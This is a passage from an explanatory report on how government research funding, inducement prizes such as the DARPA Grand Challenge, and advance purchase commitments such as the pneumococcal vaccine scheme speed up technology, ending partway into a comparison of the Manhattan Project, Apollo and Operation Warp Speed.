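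Researchers found that a 10 per cent increase in government funding leads to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in private research spending, so public money adds to private spending rather than crowding it out. The dollar amount depends on how much each side already spends. In an industry where firms spend $50 million and the government $10 million, an extra $1 million of public money would bring in another $2.5 million to $3 million from firms. Firms in the same industry abroad also spent more.

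In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied whether this research makes the economy more productive. They classified every major change in the research budgets of five large US agencies since the Second World War, to isolate changes that were largely unexpected and unrelated to other causes of growth. They then tracked business productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital that firms use.

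After non-defence research budgets increased, productivity rose gradually, with a clear effect only after 8 to 15 years. A 1 per cent increase in the stock of government research eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 per cent. Part of this gain was indirect, because states and cities also built more schools, roads and power systems after the budgets rose.

With that indirect part removed, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140 to 210 per cent. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. The stock of non-defence research has averaged 3.9 per cent of national income, so adding 1 per cent to it costs 0.039 per cent of national income. They estimate that this raises output by about 0.06 per cent, or roughly $1.50 a year for each dollar added.

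Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research leads to a lasting rise in productivity within 15 years. Private research spending rose after defence budgets did, but later fell back. Moretti and colleagues found that the private research prompted by defence spending did raise productivity. The two results are not directly comparable, because Moretti and colleagues compared industries and firms in many countries, while Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the whole American economy, where secrecy and a focus on late-stage development may limit the spillovers from military work. Fieldhouse and Mertens also say that the gains may take longer than 15 years to appear, and their defence estimates are very imprecise. The evidence that defence research attracts private money is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the economy more productive.

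### Scarce researchers and sudden stops

Most of these studies estimate the effect of modest changes in funding. A government in a hurry may want to spend far more at once, and then the supply of researchers limits how much the extra money can achieve. Gross and Sampat note that when OSRD chose projects, research talent was scarcer than money. Training new scientists takes years, so at first a government that spends more mostly has to compete for existing ones.

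The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that a significant part of any increase in US government research spending goes into higher pay for scientists, because salaries make up most of the cost of research and the number of scientists grows slowly. He estimated that studies that ignore this may overstate the effect of the spending by 30 to 50 per cent. Firms without government money also have to pay the higher salaries, and may do less research as a result.

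Pay rose at the small energy firms as well. Howell (2019) found that a first award increased a firm's payroll by 29 per cent, its staff by 19 per cent and its average wage by 11 per cent. In *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages*, Howell and Brown found that the gains went to people already at the firm before the award, and rose with their length of service. Howell's explanation is that firms short of cash had promised staff higher pay later in return for lower pay at the start. This differs from the process Goolsbee described, because a $150,000 grant is too small to change what engineers earn across the country. But in both cases part of the money raises pay without adding researchers.

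Rapid growth in funding can also do harm if it stops suddenly. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then let it fall behind inflation. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded that the surge and slowdown caused serious problems in the job market for researchers, especially younger scientists whose careers depended on winning grants.

Howell, Tania Babina and others studied what happens to university researchers when federal funding in their field falls sharply. Using records from 22 universities, they found that a cut nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech company. Researchers also published less, particularly basic and highly cited work. Yet their chance of appearing as an inventor on a patent doubled, so the cuts would look helpful if judged only by patents. Private companies had replaced some of the federal money, and they have more reason to claim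 ownership of the results.

### From patents to dates

To show that funding sped up a technology, a study needs the date the technology arrived and an estimate of when it would have arrived without the funding. Patent counts and spending are poor substitutes. Suppose a new kind of battery requires four steps in sequence, each taking at least two years. Doubling the number of teams may double the number of patents, but the battery will still take at least eight years. Yet a grant that removes an obstacle might save three years and lead to only one patent.

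The productivity estimate is easier to convert into time. If productivity normally grows by 1 per cent a year, a gain of 0.2 per cent means the economy reaches a given level of productivity about ten weeks early. But this is an average over the whole economy, so it cannot show when any particular technology arrived.

The table matches each study to the four senses of acceleration: an earlier start, more attempts in parallel, faster attempts, and faster spread of a working product.

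| Study | What the researchers measured | Sense of acceleration it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and Sampat on wartime contracts | Patents, new firms and employment | More attempts after the war; the history of the projects also suggests an earlier start |
| Howell on energy grants | Venture capital, patents and revenue | An earlier start and more attempts, by firms that were short of money |
| Howell and colleagues on Air Force topics | Military adoption, venture capital and patents | More attempts, with some support for faster spread |
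| Azoulay and colleagues on medical grants | Private patents | More attempts by private firms |
| Moretti and colleagues on defence research | Private research spending and productivity | More attempts or better-funded ones, without showing which |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens on non-defence research | Productivity across the economy | Possibly all four, since a technology must be in use to raise productivity, but the effects cannot be separated |

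None of the six studies directly tests whether money makes an individual attempt faster. The only estimate in them of acceleration in years is for radar. In 1946 MIT wrote that five years of wartime work had advanced knowledge in the field by 25 years, which Gross and Sampat quote as a sign of how far OSRD pushed the technology. But MIT was judging its own work, and there is no comparison to show how radar would have developed without that work.

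## Do prizes produce inventions that would not have come anyway?

Prizes attract competitors, often more than the money on offer would justify. It is harder to show that prizes produce inventions that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The best statistical evidence comes from English farm machinery, where prizes raised patenting in some years and had no measurable effect in others. The best-documented case is an American race for driverless vehicles, in which the entrants improved greatly in 19 months but drew on years of grant-funded research.

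### How an inducement prize works

The funder first chooses a goal and a test that shows whether anyone has reached it. In 2005 the military research agency DARPA wanted vehicles that could carry supplies over rough ground without a driver. To pass its test, a vehicle had to complete a 132-mile desert course in under ten hours with no human help. DARPA revealed the route only two hours before each team started so that teams could not rehearse it, according to its report to Congress (DARPA 2006).

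Disputes are more likely when the test for winning a prize is vague. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument that could measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of work, but the government disputed whether he had met the conditions, and he waited until 1773 for part of the money (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, 2011).

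The funder also sets a deadline, which it may have to extend. In 1877 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered a gold medal for a machine that bound cut corn into sheaves. The judges found no entry good enough, so they kept the competition open. The American inventor Cyrus McCormick won a year later with an improved machine.

A prize's eligibility and ownership rules affect what new work it can bring in. DARPA wanted people who had never worked for the military, so it barred teams from spending federal money on the race. The Royal Society of Arts, which also gave prizes for inventions, at first refused them for patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, which covers several thousand of the society's prizes, shows that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually chose the patent. A funder that asks winners to give up their patent rights may therefore attract mainly inventions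 with little market value.

A prize can reward reaching a standard or beating the other entrants. With a standard, the funder never pays for a poor result, but it has to guess what is possible. If it aims too low, it pays for something that was about to appear anyway, and if it aims too high, nobody tries. A prize for the best entry avoids the guess, but somebody wins even if every entry is useless, and a team that is far ahead has little reason to improve. DARPA combined the two by paying only the fastest vehicle, and only if it finished within ten hours, so in 2005 three other vehicles met the standard but won nothing.

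### Medals for farm machinery

Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements in the Royal Agricultural Society's annual competitions, and the Society made 1,986 awards. Its engineers tested reaping machines on working farms and measured the force needed to pull each plough. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas matched the entries and prizes to British patents from the same period.

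The average money prize was only about a third of the price of a single machine. Yet doubling the prize money in a category raised the number of entries by 7 per cent, and each extra medal raised it by 12 per cent. The number of money prizes mattered more than their size. Doubling the number brought in 23 per cent more entries, while making the prizes larger brought in slightly fewer. Brunt and colleagues conclude that inventors wanted the Society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers.

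More entries do not necessarily mean more inventions, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents. As in the studies of grants, the difficulty was that the Society may have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly. But from 1856 to 1872 it rotated the prizes between three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle, whatever the state of the technology. In those years an extra medal increased patents in its field by 8 per cent, and a gold medal by 12 to 16 per cent. Doubling the prize money added less than 1 per cent. Over the whole century, neither money nor medals had a measurable effect on patents.

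That contrast is puzzling because, if the Society had favoured fast-moving fields, prizes should have looked more effective outside the rotation years, when it was free to choose. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation helped by giving inventors longer notice, but longer notice also made it easier to time an invention for the prize. An inventor who finished a reaper a year before harvesting machines were due could hold it back, and patents would then rise in the prize year even if the prize had produced nothing new.

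Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They tested whether inventors had switched from other kinds of machinery to the kinds with prizes, and found no sign of it. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the list of prizes what farmers needed. The study is good evidence that prizes attract entrants, but weaker evidence that they increase the total number of inventions.

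### The DARPA Grand Challenge

In 2000 Congress set a target for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The military had already funded research for more than a decade, including a DARPA-funded land vehicle in the 1980s, but by 2002 this work had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* (2006). DARPA decided that a prize would be the quickest and most cost-effective way to bring in new people. It offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours.

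Nobody won the prize in the first race, on 13 March 2004. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), 15 vehicles qualified, but two withdrew before the start, four crashed or broke down in the starting area, and another flipped over at its first sharp turn. The vehicle that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, left the road and got stuck after 7.4 miles.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005. 195 teams applied, 160 of them new. DARPA judged them by video and visited 118. It then chose 23 for the final after a week of trials. Five vehicles completed the course, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon. All but one of the finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

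The third race, in 2007, took place in a mock city, where vehicles had to merge into traffic, cross junctions and obey traffic laws. This time DARPA combined push and pull. DARPA (2006) invited teams to apply for up to $1 million each in development money, in return for giving the government limited rights to use the technology. Teams could also enter without this funding. Eleven teams won grants, according to *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, a notice from PAVE, Princeton University's team.

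Congress then let DARPA's power to award prizes lapse. New Atlas reported that the agency planned to give the winners trophies instead, until a senior defence official approved cash prizes. Carnegie Mellon took first place, followed by Stanford and Virginia Tech.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of city streets with traffic |
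| Teams at the outset | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles that qualified for the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Vehicles that finished | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Prize money paid | None | $2 million | $3.5 million |
| Development grants to teams | None | None | Up to $1 million each for 11 teams |

The prizes were a small part of the cost. DARPA spent about $7.8 million on running the 2005 race, nearly four times the prize. This paid for things such as site visits, tracking equipment and surveys of desert wildlife. The 2007 race had a total budget of about $30 million, according to New Equipment Digest (2017).

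Prizes like this one are cheap for the funder partly because the losers pay for most of the work. The teams spent their own and their sponsors' money. Stanford's 2005 entry cost about $500,000. If the $2 million prize had been its only reason to enter, Stanford would have needed at least a one in four chance of winning to expect to recover that cost. The 43 teams in the trials had more than 1,000 members, who gave up much of their own time. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for a $10 million private spaceflight prize.

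### From the race to an industry

In 2009 Google asked Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's 2005 team, to build a self-driving car. His first five hires had all taken part in the 2007 race. Other competitors founded or led the driverless-car companies Aurora, Argo and Zoox. Google's project became Waymo, which operates driverless fleets in five American cities, according to R&D World.

Larry Burns, who headed research and planning at General Motors in 2007, told New Equipment Digest that car company chiefs at the time expected self-driving cars to arrive between 2030 and 2040. He thought Google's founders had brought the industry forward by at least a decade. Burns was a consultant to Waymo when he said this, and he was crediting Google's money, not the prize. Anthony Tether, who ran DARPA in 2007, argued that Google's money came because the race had shown that the cars could work. That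 is plausible, since Google's co-founder Larry Page attended the 2007 final, though he also knew Thrun personally. DARPA (2014) conceded that the effect of its races on the technology was not easy to quantify.

### What did the prize add?

One objection is that the leading teams owed their success to grants. *Say Hello to Stanley* recounts that Carnegie Mellon had used multimillion-dollar military grants to work on unmanned vehicles. University teams took the first three places in 2005. Communications of the ACM's *Robots in the Desert* (2005) treated the result as evidence for funding academic research, just as DARPA was cutting its contracts with universities. DARPA barred teams from spending federal money on the race, but researchers could still use what they had learned from earlier grants.

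The prize depended on push funding, but that does not make it unnecessary. Carnegie Mellon had military grants before 2004, yet its vehicle drove only 7.4 miles in that year's race. The competition made teams combine sensors, software and a vehicle into a system that worked at speed. Earlier research had concentrated on understanding the underlying problems and often produced very slow prototypes.

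Some of the progress between the two races may have come from having more time. Teams had only about a year to prepare for the first race, and returning teams had another 19 months before the second. Yet Stanford formed its team in July 2004 and won the second race 15 months later. It could learn from the first race because DARPA had published the entrants' technical papers. Publishing them offset some of the secrecy that prizes encourage.

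Prizes may also favour rich entrants, since nobody is paid until the end. For the 2005 Grand Challenge, Carnegie Mellon mapped nearly 3,000 miles of desert roads and had 13 people editing its route on the morning of the race. Stanford's sponsors included Volkswagen and a venture capital firm. But the Gray Team, a small group from Louisiana with a modest budget, came fourth, 16 minutes behind one of Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Money isn't everything to mastering the Grand Challenge*. This shows that a small team could compete, but it doesn't show how many good teams stayed away. Of the 195 applicants, 59 did not send the required video of their vehicle, which could reflect a lack of money, time or skill.

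Counting only winners can also understate what a prize adds. David Hall's vehicle stopped after 26 miles in the 2005 race, but he had built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that could detect a person-sized object up to 500 feet away. Scientific American considered the teams' innovations, including some by teams that failed to finish, more important than the race itself.

The evidence suggests that the prize sped up the development of driverless vehicles by increasing the number of serious attempts and persuading investors to start earlier. The size of the effect is unknown because there was no similar technology without a prize to compare it with.

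### The prizes nobody won

People remember successful prizes better than unclaimed ones, which makes prizes look more reliable than they are. In 1852 the Royal Agricultural Society offered £1,000 for a cheap substitute for guano, an expensive fertiliser imported from Peru. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, records that nobody won the prize.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic count, listing 18 inducement prizes. Funders had awarded 12 in full and one in part. Two had ended without a winner, and three were still open. The 12 full awards took a median of three years.

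These figures are probably too favourable. Cuéllar and colleagues were proposing new prizes and offered the list as examples. Fifteen of the 18 came from a single organisation, the XPRIZE Foundation, and one entry stands for hundreds of separate contests on the website Kaggle. The median also leaves out the two unclaimed prizes, for cheap genome sequencing and a private Moon landing, which stayed open for 7 and 11 years. If those two are counted as taking longer than any of the others, and the partial award is included, the median rises to four years. The list also gives the DARPA race only one year, from 2004 to 2005, although DARPA launched it in February 2003.

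Even a complete list of prizes would not show how many of the inventions would have come anyway. A funder can get every prize won by offering prizes only for things that firms are about to finish. An unclaimed prize may still speed up a technology. Nobody won DARPA's $1 million prize in 2004, but 35 of the teams that had applied came back the next year.

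## Do promised purchases speed up a technology?

A prize pays once, when somebody reaches the goal, while a promised purchase pays for every unit a firm delivers and so also rewards cheap production and wide use. The prospect of sales makes private research worth doing, and larger volumes help firms cut their costs. There is good evidence for both effects when engineers already know roughly how to make the product, but much less evidence that a promise to buy can bring forward an invention that still depends on new science.

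### Sales that pay for research

Suppose a firm could spend $100 million trying to develop a new sensor, with an even chance of success. If it succeeds, it expects to sell a million sensors at a profit of $100 each, before research costs. Its expected profit from sales is therefore $50 million, less than the research would cost, so it does not try. If the government promises to buy two million more on the same terms, the expected profit from sales rises to $150 million and the research becomes worth doing.

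The promise has to cover the price as well as the quantity, because buyers might otherwise force the price down once the technology has been developed, a risk known as hold-up. In *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change*, Arnesen and Glennerster give the example of heat-tolerant sorghum. If a heatwave destroyed other crops, governments might press the sorghum's inventor to sell it at cost.

In *The Private R&D Investment Response to Federal Design and Technical Competitions* (1988), Frank Lichtenberg used data on American companies during the defence build-up of the early 1980s to test whether firms respond to the prospect of sales to the government. He estimated that an extra dollar of competitive contracts led companies to spend about 54 cents more on their own research. Contracts without competition tended to reduce private research. The companies risked somewhat less than the 54 cents,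 because the Defense Department let contractors recover part of their research costs through the prices of other contracts.

Competition may do less for basic research, since rivals can use the results too. *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) compared companies' government contracts with their scientific papers and found that contracts encouraged corporate science when they offered the prospect of guaranteed sales later. The two findings are compatible, because a firm may work hardest to win a contract when it has rivals, yet invest in science only if winning brings years of secure sales.

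### Costs that fall with volume

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this relationship an experience curve, and usually write it as:

*c* = *c*₀ × (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the number of units made so far, *c* is the cost of the next one, and *c*₀ is what a unit cost when the total was *x*₀. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so a 20 per cent fall per doubling means *b* is about 0.32. Other costs may fall more slowly. Wright found that raw material costs fell by only about 5 per cent per doubling, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019).

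Suppose a company has made 1,000 batteries, the latest of which cost $100, and its costs fall by 20 per cent per doubling.

| Batteries made so far | Doublings | Cost of the next battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | $100 |
| 2,000 | 1 | $80 |
| 4,000 | 2 | $64 |
| 8,000 | 3 | $51 |
| 16,000 | 4 | $41 |
| 32,000 | 5 | $33 |

The first doubling of production takes 1,000 more batteries and cuts the cost of each later one by $20, while the fifth takes 16,000 more and cuts it by $8. An order therefore lowers costs most when it comes early. If ordinary customers will pay only $50, the company needs to make about 8,600 batteries before it can sell to them without a loss. A government that covers the difference until then spends about $107,000 and can then stop paying.

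This calculation assumes that higher volume causes costs to fall. But lower costs also raise volume, because people buy more of a product as it gets cheaper. Costs may also fall with time, as better materials and machines arrive from other industries. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that output grows steadily in most industries, so experience and time rise together and their effects are hard to separate statistically.

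Data from the Second World War can help avoid both problems. The armed forces bought weapons because they needed them in battle, whether or not prices had fallen, and their orders rose steeply, levelled off and then dropped. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this pattern to separate the effect of production volume on costs from the effect of time. One of their examples is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly output peaked at 400 that September and fell sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This suggests that the labour needed depended more on how many cars Ford had already made than on how many it was making that month.

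The researchers assembled three datasets on American military production. The table shows how much costs fell with each doubling, after allowing for the passage of time.

| Data | Fall per doubling of output to date | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, mostly for aircraft (152 monthly series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of more than 500 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the army | 7% | 54% |

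Volume and time therefore mattered about equally, though products varied widely. The result is most reliable for labour. For contract prices, the effect of volume disappears when the analysis allows each branch its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research spending. Earlier work on wartime cargo ships traced much of the apparent learning to new machinery. A large order may lower costs by leading a firm to buy better machines, even if its workers learn little.

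The subsidy a government must budget for depends on how much of the fall in cost comes from volume. If volume accounts for only half of the fall in the battery's cost, orders alone would have to reach about 74,000 batteries, instead of 8,600, to bring the cost down to $50. The subsidy would be about $640,000, six times as much. Waiting would achieve part of the reduction for free, but would delay the product.

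### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts transistors and other components on a single piece of semiconductor, which saves space and removes the failure-prone wiring between parts. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) recounts that Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in September 1958 without government funding, though he knew that the military wanted smaller electronics. In July 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent for a version that suited mass production.

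The armed forces were paying for other ideas at the time. The Army spent $26 million on micromodules (stacks of tiny separate parts), the Navy backed circuits made from thin films, and the Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", in which a block of material would act as a whole circuit. Kilby's device did not fit any of these programmes, but the Air Force then gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop it.

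Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, written in the mid-1960s, credits the invention and rapid growth of integrated circuits largely to military management. The dates support the claim about growth better than the one about invention. Military demand gave companies a reason to invent the circuit, but they developed the successful design with their own money.

Private customers were slow to buy integrated circuits. IBM, the largest of them, decided against using the circuits in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. The Computer History Museum reports that Apollo used about 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each. By 1965 the Minuteman program had become the largest buyer.

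The table combines Slomovic's figures for shipments with average prices from John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971).

| Year | Shipments | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
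| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

Up to the end of 1965, the government bought almost four-fifths of all circuits shipped, by value. Dividing the value of shipments by price gives a rough count of circuits sold, which implies that the price fell by about a quarter each time the number sold doubled. This understates the improvement, because a typical circuit also came to contain more components. In 1965 Fairchild sold a simple two-gate circuit for 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). Because output rose every year, these figures cannot show how much of the fall in price came from volume and how much from time.

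The purchases helped in other ways too. Slomovic notes that the government made payments as work progressed, which gave firms cash and reduced their risk, so the contracts contained some push funding. The government also wanted more than one supplier for each part, which spread know-how between companies. Military use gave other buyers evidence that the circuits worked. Noyce reported in 1964 that the circuits in the Apollo computer had run a total of 19 million hours with only two failures.

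Without these orders, mass production would probably have started later, since the largest private customer had turned the technology down, but nobody knows how much later. Commercial buyers were already interested by late 1964, when manufacturers quoted about $3 for a simple circuit in bulk. The next big advance, the microprocessor, didn't need a military customer. Intel introduced it in 1971, and the first demand came from calculator makers.

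### Cargo for the space station

In the mid-2000s NASA gave Kistler Aerospace a contract related to supplying the International Space Station, then withdrew it after legal challenges. Clancy and colleagues recount that NASA replaced it with an open competition called Commercial Orbital Transportation Services. Companies designed their own rockets and capsules, and NASA paid them fixed amounts for reaching milestones such as a design review or a test flight.

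In 2006 NASA selected SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler, which had taken over the earlier Kistler business. Rocketplane Kistler missed a milestone that required it to raise private money. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and used the rest to bring in Orbital Sciences. Under an ordinary development contract, NASA might have had to choose between rescuing the company and writing off much more.

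NASA eventually paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million, and each company invested more of its own money than it received. Both had a buyer in NASA, which in December 2008 ordered 12 cargo deliveries from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and 8 from Orbital for $1.9 billion, although neither company had yet flown the rocket it would use. SpaceX reached the space station in May 2012 and Orbital in September 2013.

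The savings appear to have been large. In 2011 NASA used its standard cost model to estimate that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4 billion under a traditional NASA programme and $1.7 billion under a more commercial one. SpaceX had spent about $300 million, plus $90 million on an earlier, smaller rocket. The model was based on earlier government projects, so the gap partly reflects how SpaceX ran its business, which was not due only to the form of payment. SpaceX could also build on decades of publicly funded work on rocket engines.

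It is harder to say whether the programme saved time. SpaceX made its first delivery more than two years later than originally agreed, but government rocket programmes also run late, and there was no similar project under a traditional contract to compare it with. The milestone payments and the delivery orders also overlapped, so it is impossible to tell from this programme what either would have achieved alone.

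### A guaranteed market for a vaccine

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. At the time, it was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The scheme opened in 2009 and was run by Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the scheme, describe its terms in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

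Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of these doses for ten years earned the same share of the $1.5 billion fund, as a bonus on its first doses. In return, it could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. In the first round, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the need, so each company's share of the fund was $225 million.

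A company received $7 for each early dose, made up of the $3.50 price and a $3.50 bonus. At that rate, its $225 million in bonus money would last for about 64 million doses, or a little over two years of supply. After that, it received only the $3.50 price. Over the full ten years, a company would sell 300 million doses for $1.05 billion and collect the $225 million bonus. That averages $4.25 a dose, including a bonus of $0.75, the figure Kremer and colleagues also use. Countries paid as little as $0.20 of the $3.50 price, and Gavi paid the rest.

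Because the fund linked the bonus to capacity, a company that promised half as much supply gave up half of the money. Under a simpler scheme that paid a bonus on every dose without requiring a yearly amount, a company with no rivals could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion, but more slowly.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine. By 2018 it reached nearly half of the children in those countries, even though India, the largest of them, had started only in 2017 and in just five states. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccinations saved 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, each year of healthy life gained cost $83, which is very cheap for a health programme.

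Those figures show that the vaccine was worth buying, but not that the commitment made it arrive sooner. Companies already sold an earlier version in rich countries, and versions suited to poor countries were in late clinical trials, which fits Snyder's view that the companies would probably have finished the research anyway. The commitment may have done more to bring about a third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which qualified in 2019. Gavi had reserved part of the fund for later suppliers, but the Serum Institute had also received substantial push funding.

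The case that promised purchases speed up production rests on comparing pneumococcal vaccine, which had an advance market commitment, with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. If its coverage had grown at the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have received it. But the comparison covers only two vaccines, and a vaccine catches up with the world average more easily if richer countries are slow to adopt it. There is reasonable evidence that promised purchases lead to more factory capacity and earlier use, but very weak evidence that they lead to earlier invention.

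Critics also argued that the companies received too much. The sociologist Donald Light objected that a scheme meant to encourage new vaccines had rewarded firms for ones they had already developed. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, campaigned for a price of $5 per child, compared with the original $10.50 for three doses.

Kremer and colleagues reply that too low a price could have left children without a vaccine. They calculate that if the money saved by a $2 price could buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, a risk of up to 1.5 per cent that the companies would refuse was acceptable. If it could buy one for $150, a risk of up to 25 per cent was acceptable. The defence therefore depends heavily on what else Gavi could have done with the money. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would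 probably have taken less from the start.

### When a promise to buy fails

All three cases involved products that were close to working. Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué recommend advance market commitments only where firms already have the technical ability to develop the product and make it at scale. Snyder disagrees, and told Statecraft that these commitments could also suit distant goals such as nuclear fusion, because the government pays nothing unless somebody succeeds. Cellulosic ethanol missed its targets despite a legal mandate to buy it, which shows the risk of relying on demand while the production process is immature.

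The choice of cases also makes the record look better than it might otherwise. Economists first had malaria in mind for the vaccine commitment, but the science was much harder. Snyder gives the example of a commitment that raises the chance of a malaria vaccine from 10 to 20 per cent. It might be an excellent use of money, but four times out of five it would produce no vaccine and look like a failure. The designers therefore first tested the commitment on a disease for which a vaccine was more likely. Kremer and colleagues add that companies with nearly finished products lobby harder than those with early ideas, and that politicians prefer results while they are still in office.

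A promise is also weak if firms doubt that the buyer will keep it. The vaccine donors pledged their money before the companies built capacity, and the supply contracts fixed the maximum price for ten years. Even so, Gavi grew worried about the cost and invited bids in stages, sometimes more slowly than countries wanted the vaccine. A buyer may also be too small to influence firms. The US government bought 48 per cent of American semiconductors in 1960 but 6 per cent in 1973. By the late 1970s the military struggled to interest commercial chipmakers in its special requirements, and began paying for research into the chips it wanted.

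Finally, the buyer may specify the wrong product. The Army's micromodules were a sound way to pack separate components together, but integrated circuits made separate components unnecessary. If the military had promised to buy only micromodules, it would have rewarded firms for perfecting an obsolete design. It needed small, light and reliable electronics, and a promise written in those terms would have covered both micromodules and integrated circuits.

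Even a description of what the product must do can leave out something buyers need. Arnesen and Glennerster imagine a reward for clean cement that meets set limits on carbon, price and strength. The winning cement meets them all but hardens so slowly that builders won't use it. If the government adds a maximum hardening time, it may exclude a far cleaner cement that misses the limit slightly. They suggest paying a subsidy only on cement that customers choose to buy, so that builders can reject a product whose faults the government did not foresee.

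The small payment that countries made for each vaccine dose served the same purpose. Testing demand this way matters more for a distant invention, because the need may change. If scientists wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, nobody would want even an excellent vaccine. But the payment can also deter buyers who need the product. Kremer and colleagues calculate that an increase of less than 5 per cent in the number of doses used would have been enough to justify making the pneumococcal vaccine free.

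## How did the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed combine push and pull?

The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, Apollo landed people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed paid for COVID-19 vaccines for the United States. Each had a mission target, which is a stated technical goal that the government organises its funding around. The first two relied almost entirely on push funding, while Warp Speed combined it with large purchase orders. All three were crash programmes, in which the government accepted waste and duplicated effort to move faster.

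The costs in the table are not adjusted for inflation. Those for the first two programmes come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Warp Speed figure comes from *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. Warp Speed's share of national output is based on an assumed output of about $21 trillion in 2020.

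| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An atomic bomb | People on the Moon and safely back before 1970 | 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021 |
| Cost | $2.2 billion, 1942–46 | $19.4 billion, 1960–73 | About $13 billion by the end of 2020 |
| Share of national output | 0.4% in the peak year | 0.4% in the peak year | About 0.06% in 2020 |
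| Main contracts | Refund of costs, sometimes with a fee | Refund of costs plus a fee | Development money, factory money and purchase orders |
| Parallel paths | Three ways to enrich uranium, plus plutonium | One, chosen from three on paper | Six vaccines using three technologies |
| Time taken | Three and a half years from first approval to test | Just over eight years | Seven months to the first authorised vaccine |
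| Science known at the start | Nuclear fission, but not how to make enough bomb material | Rocketry and short human spaceflights | The virus's genetic code, the protein to target and how to make usable mRNA |

### Several routes to a bomb

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons can split uranium atoms. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split one form of the metal, uranium-235, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a US Energy Department history. Only 1 in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. A bomb would need a concentrated mass of it and a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons, but nobody could test such a reaction without an enriched sample. Physicists knew roughly what material they needed, but not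 how to make it in quantity or whether it would explode.

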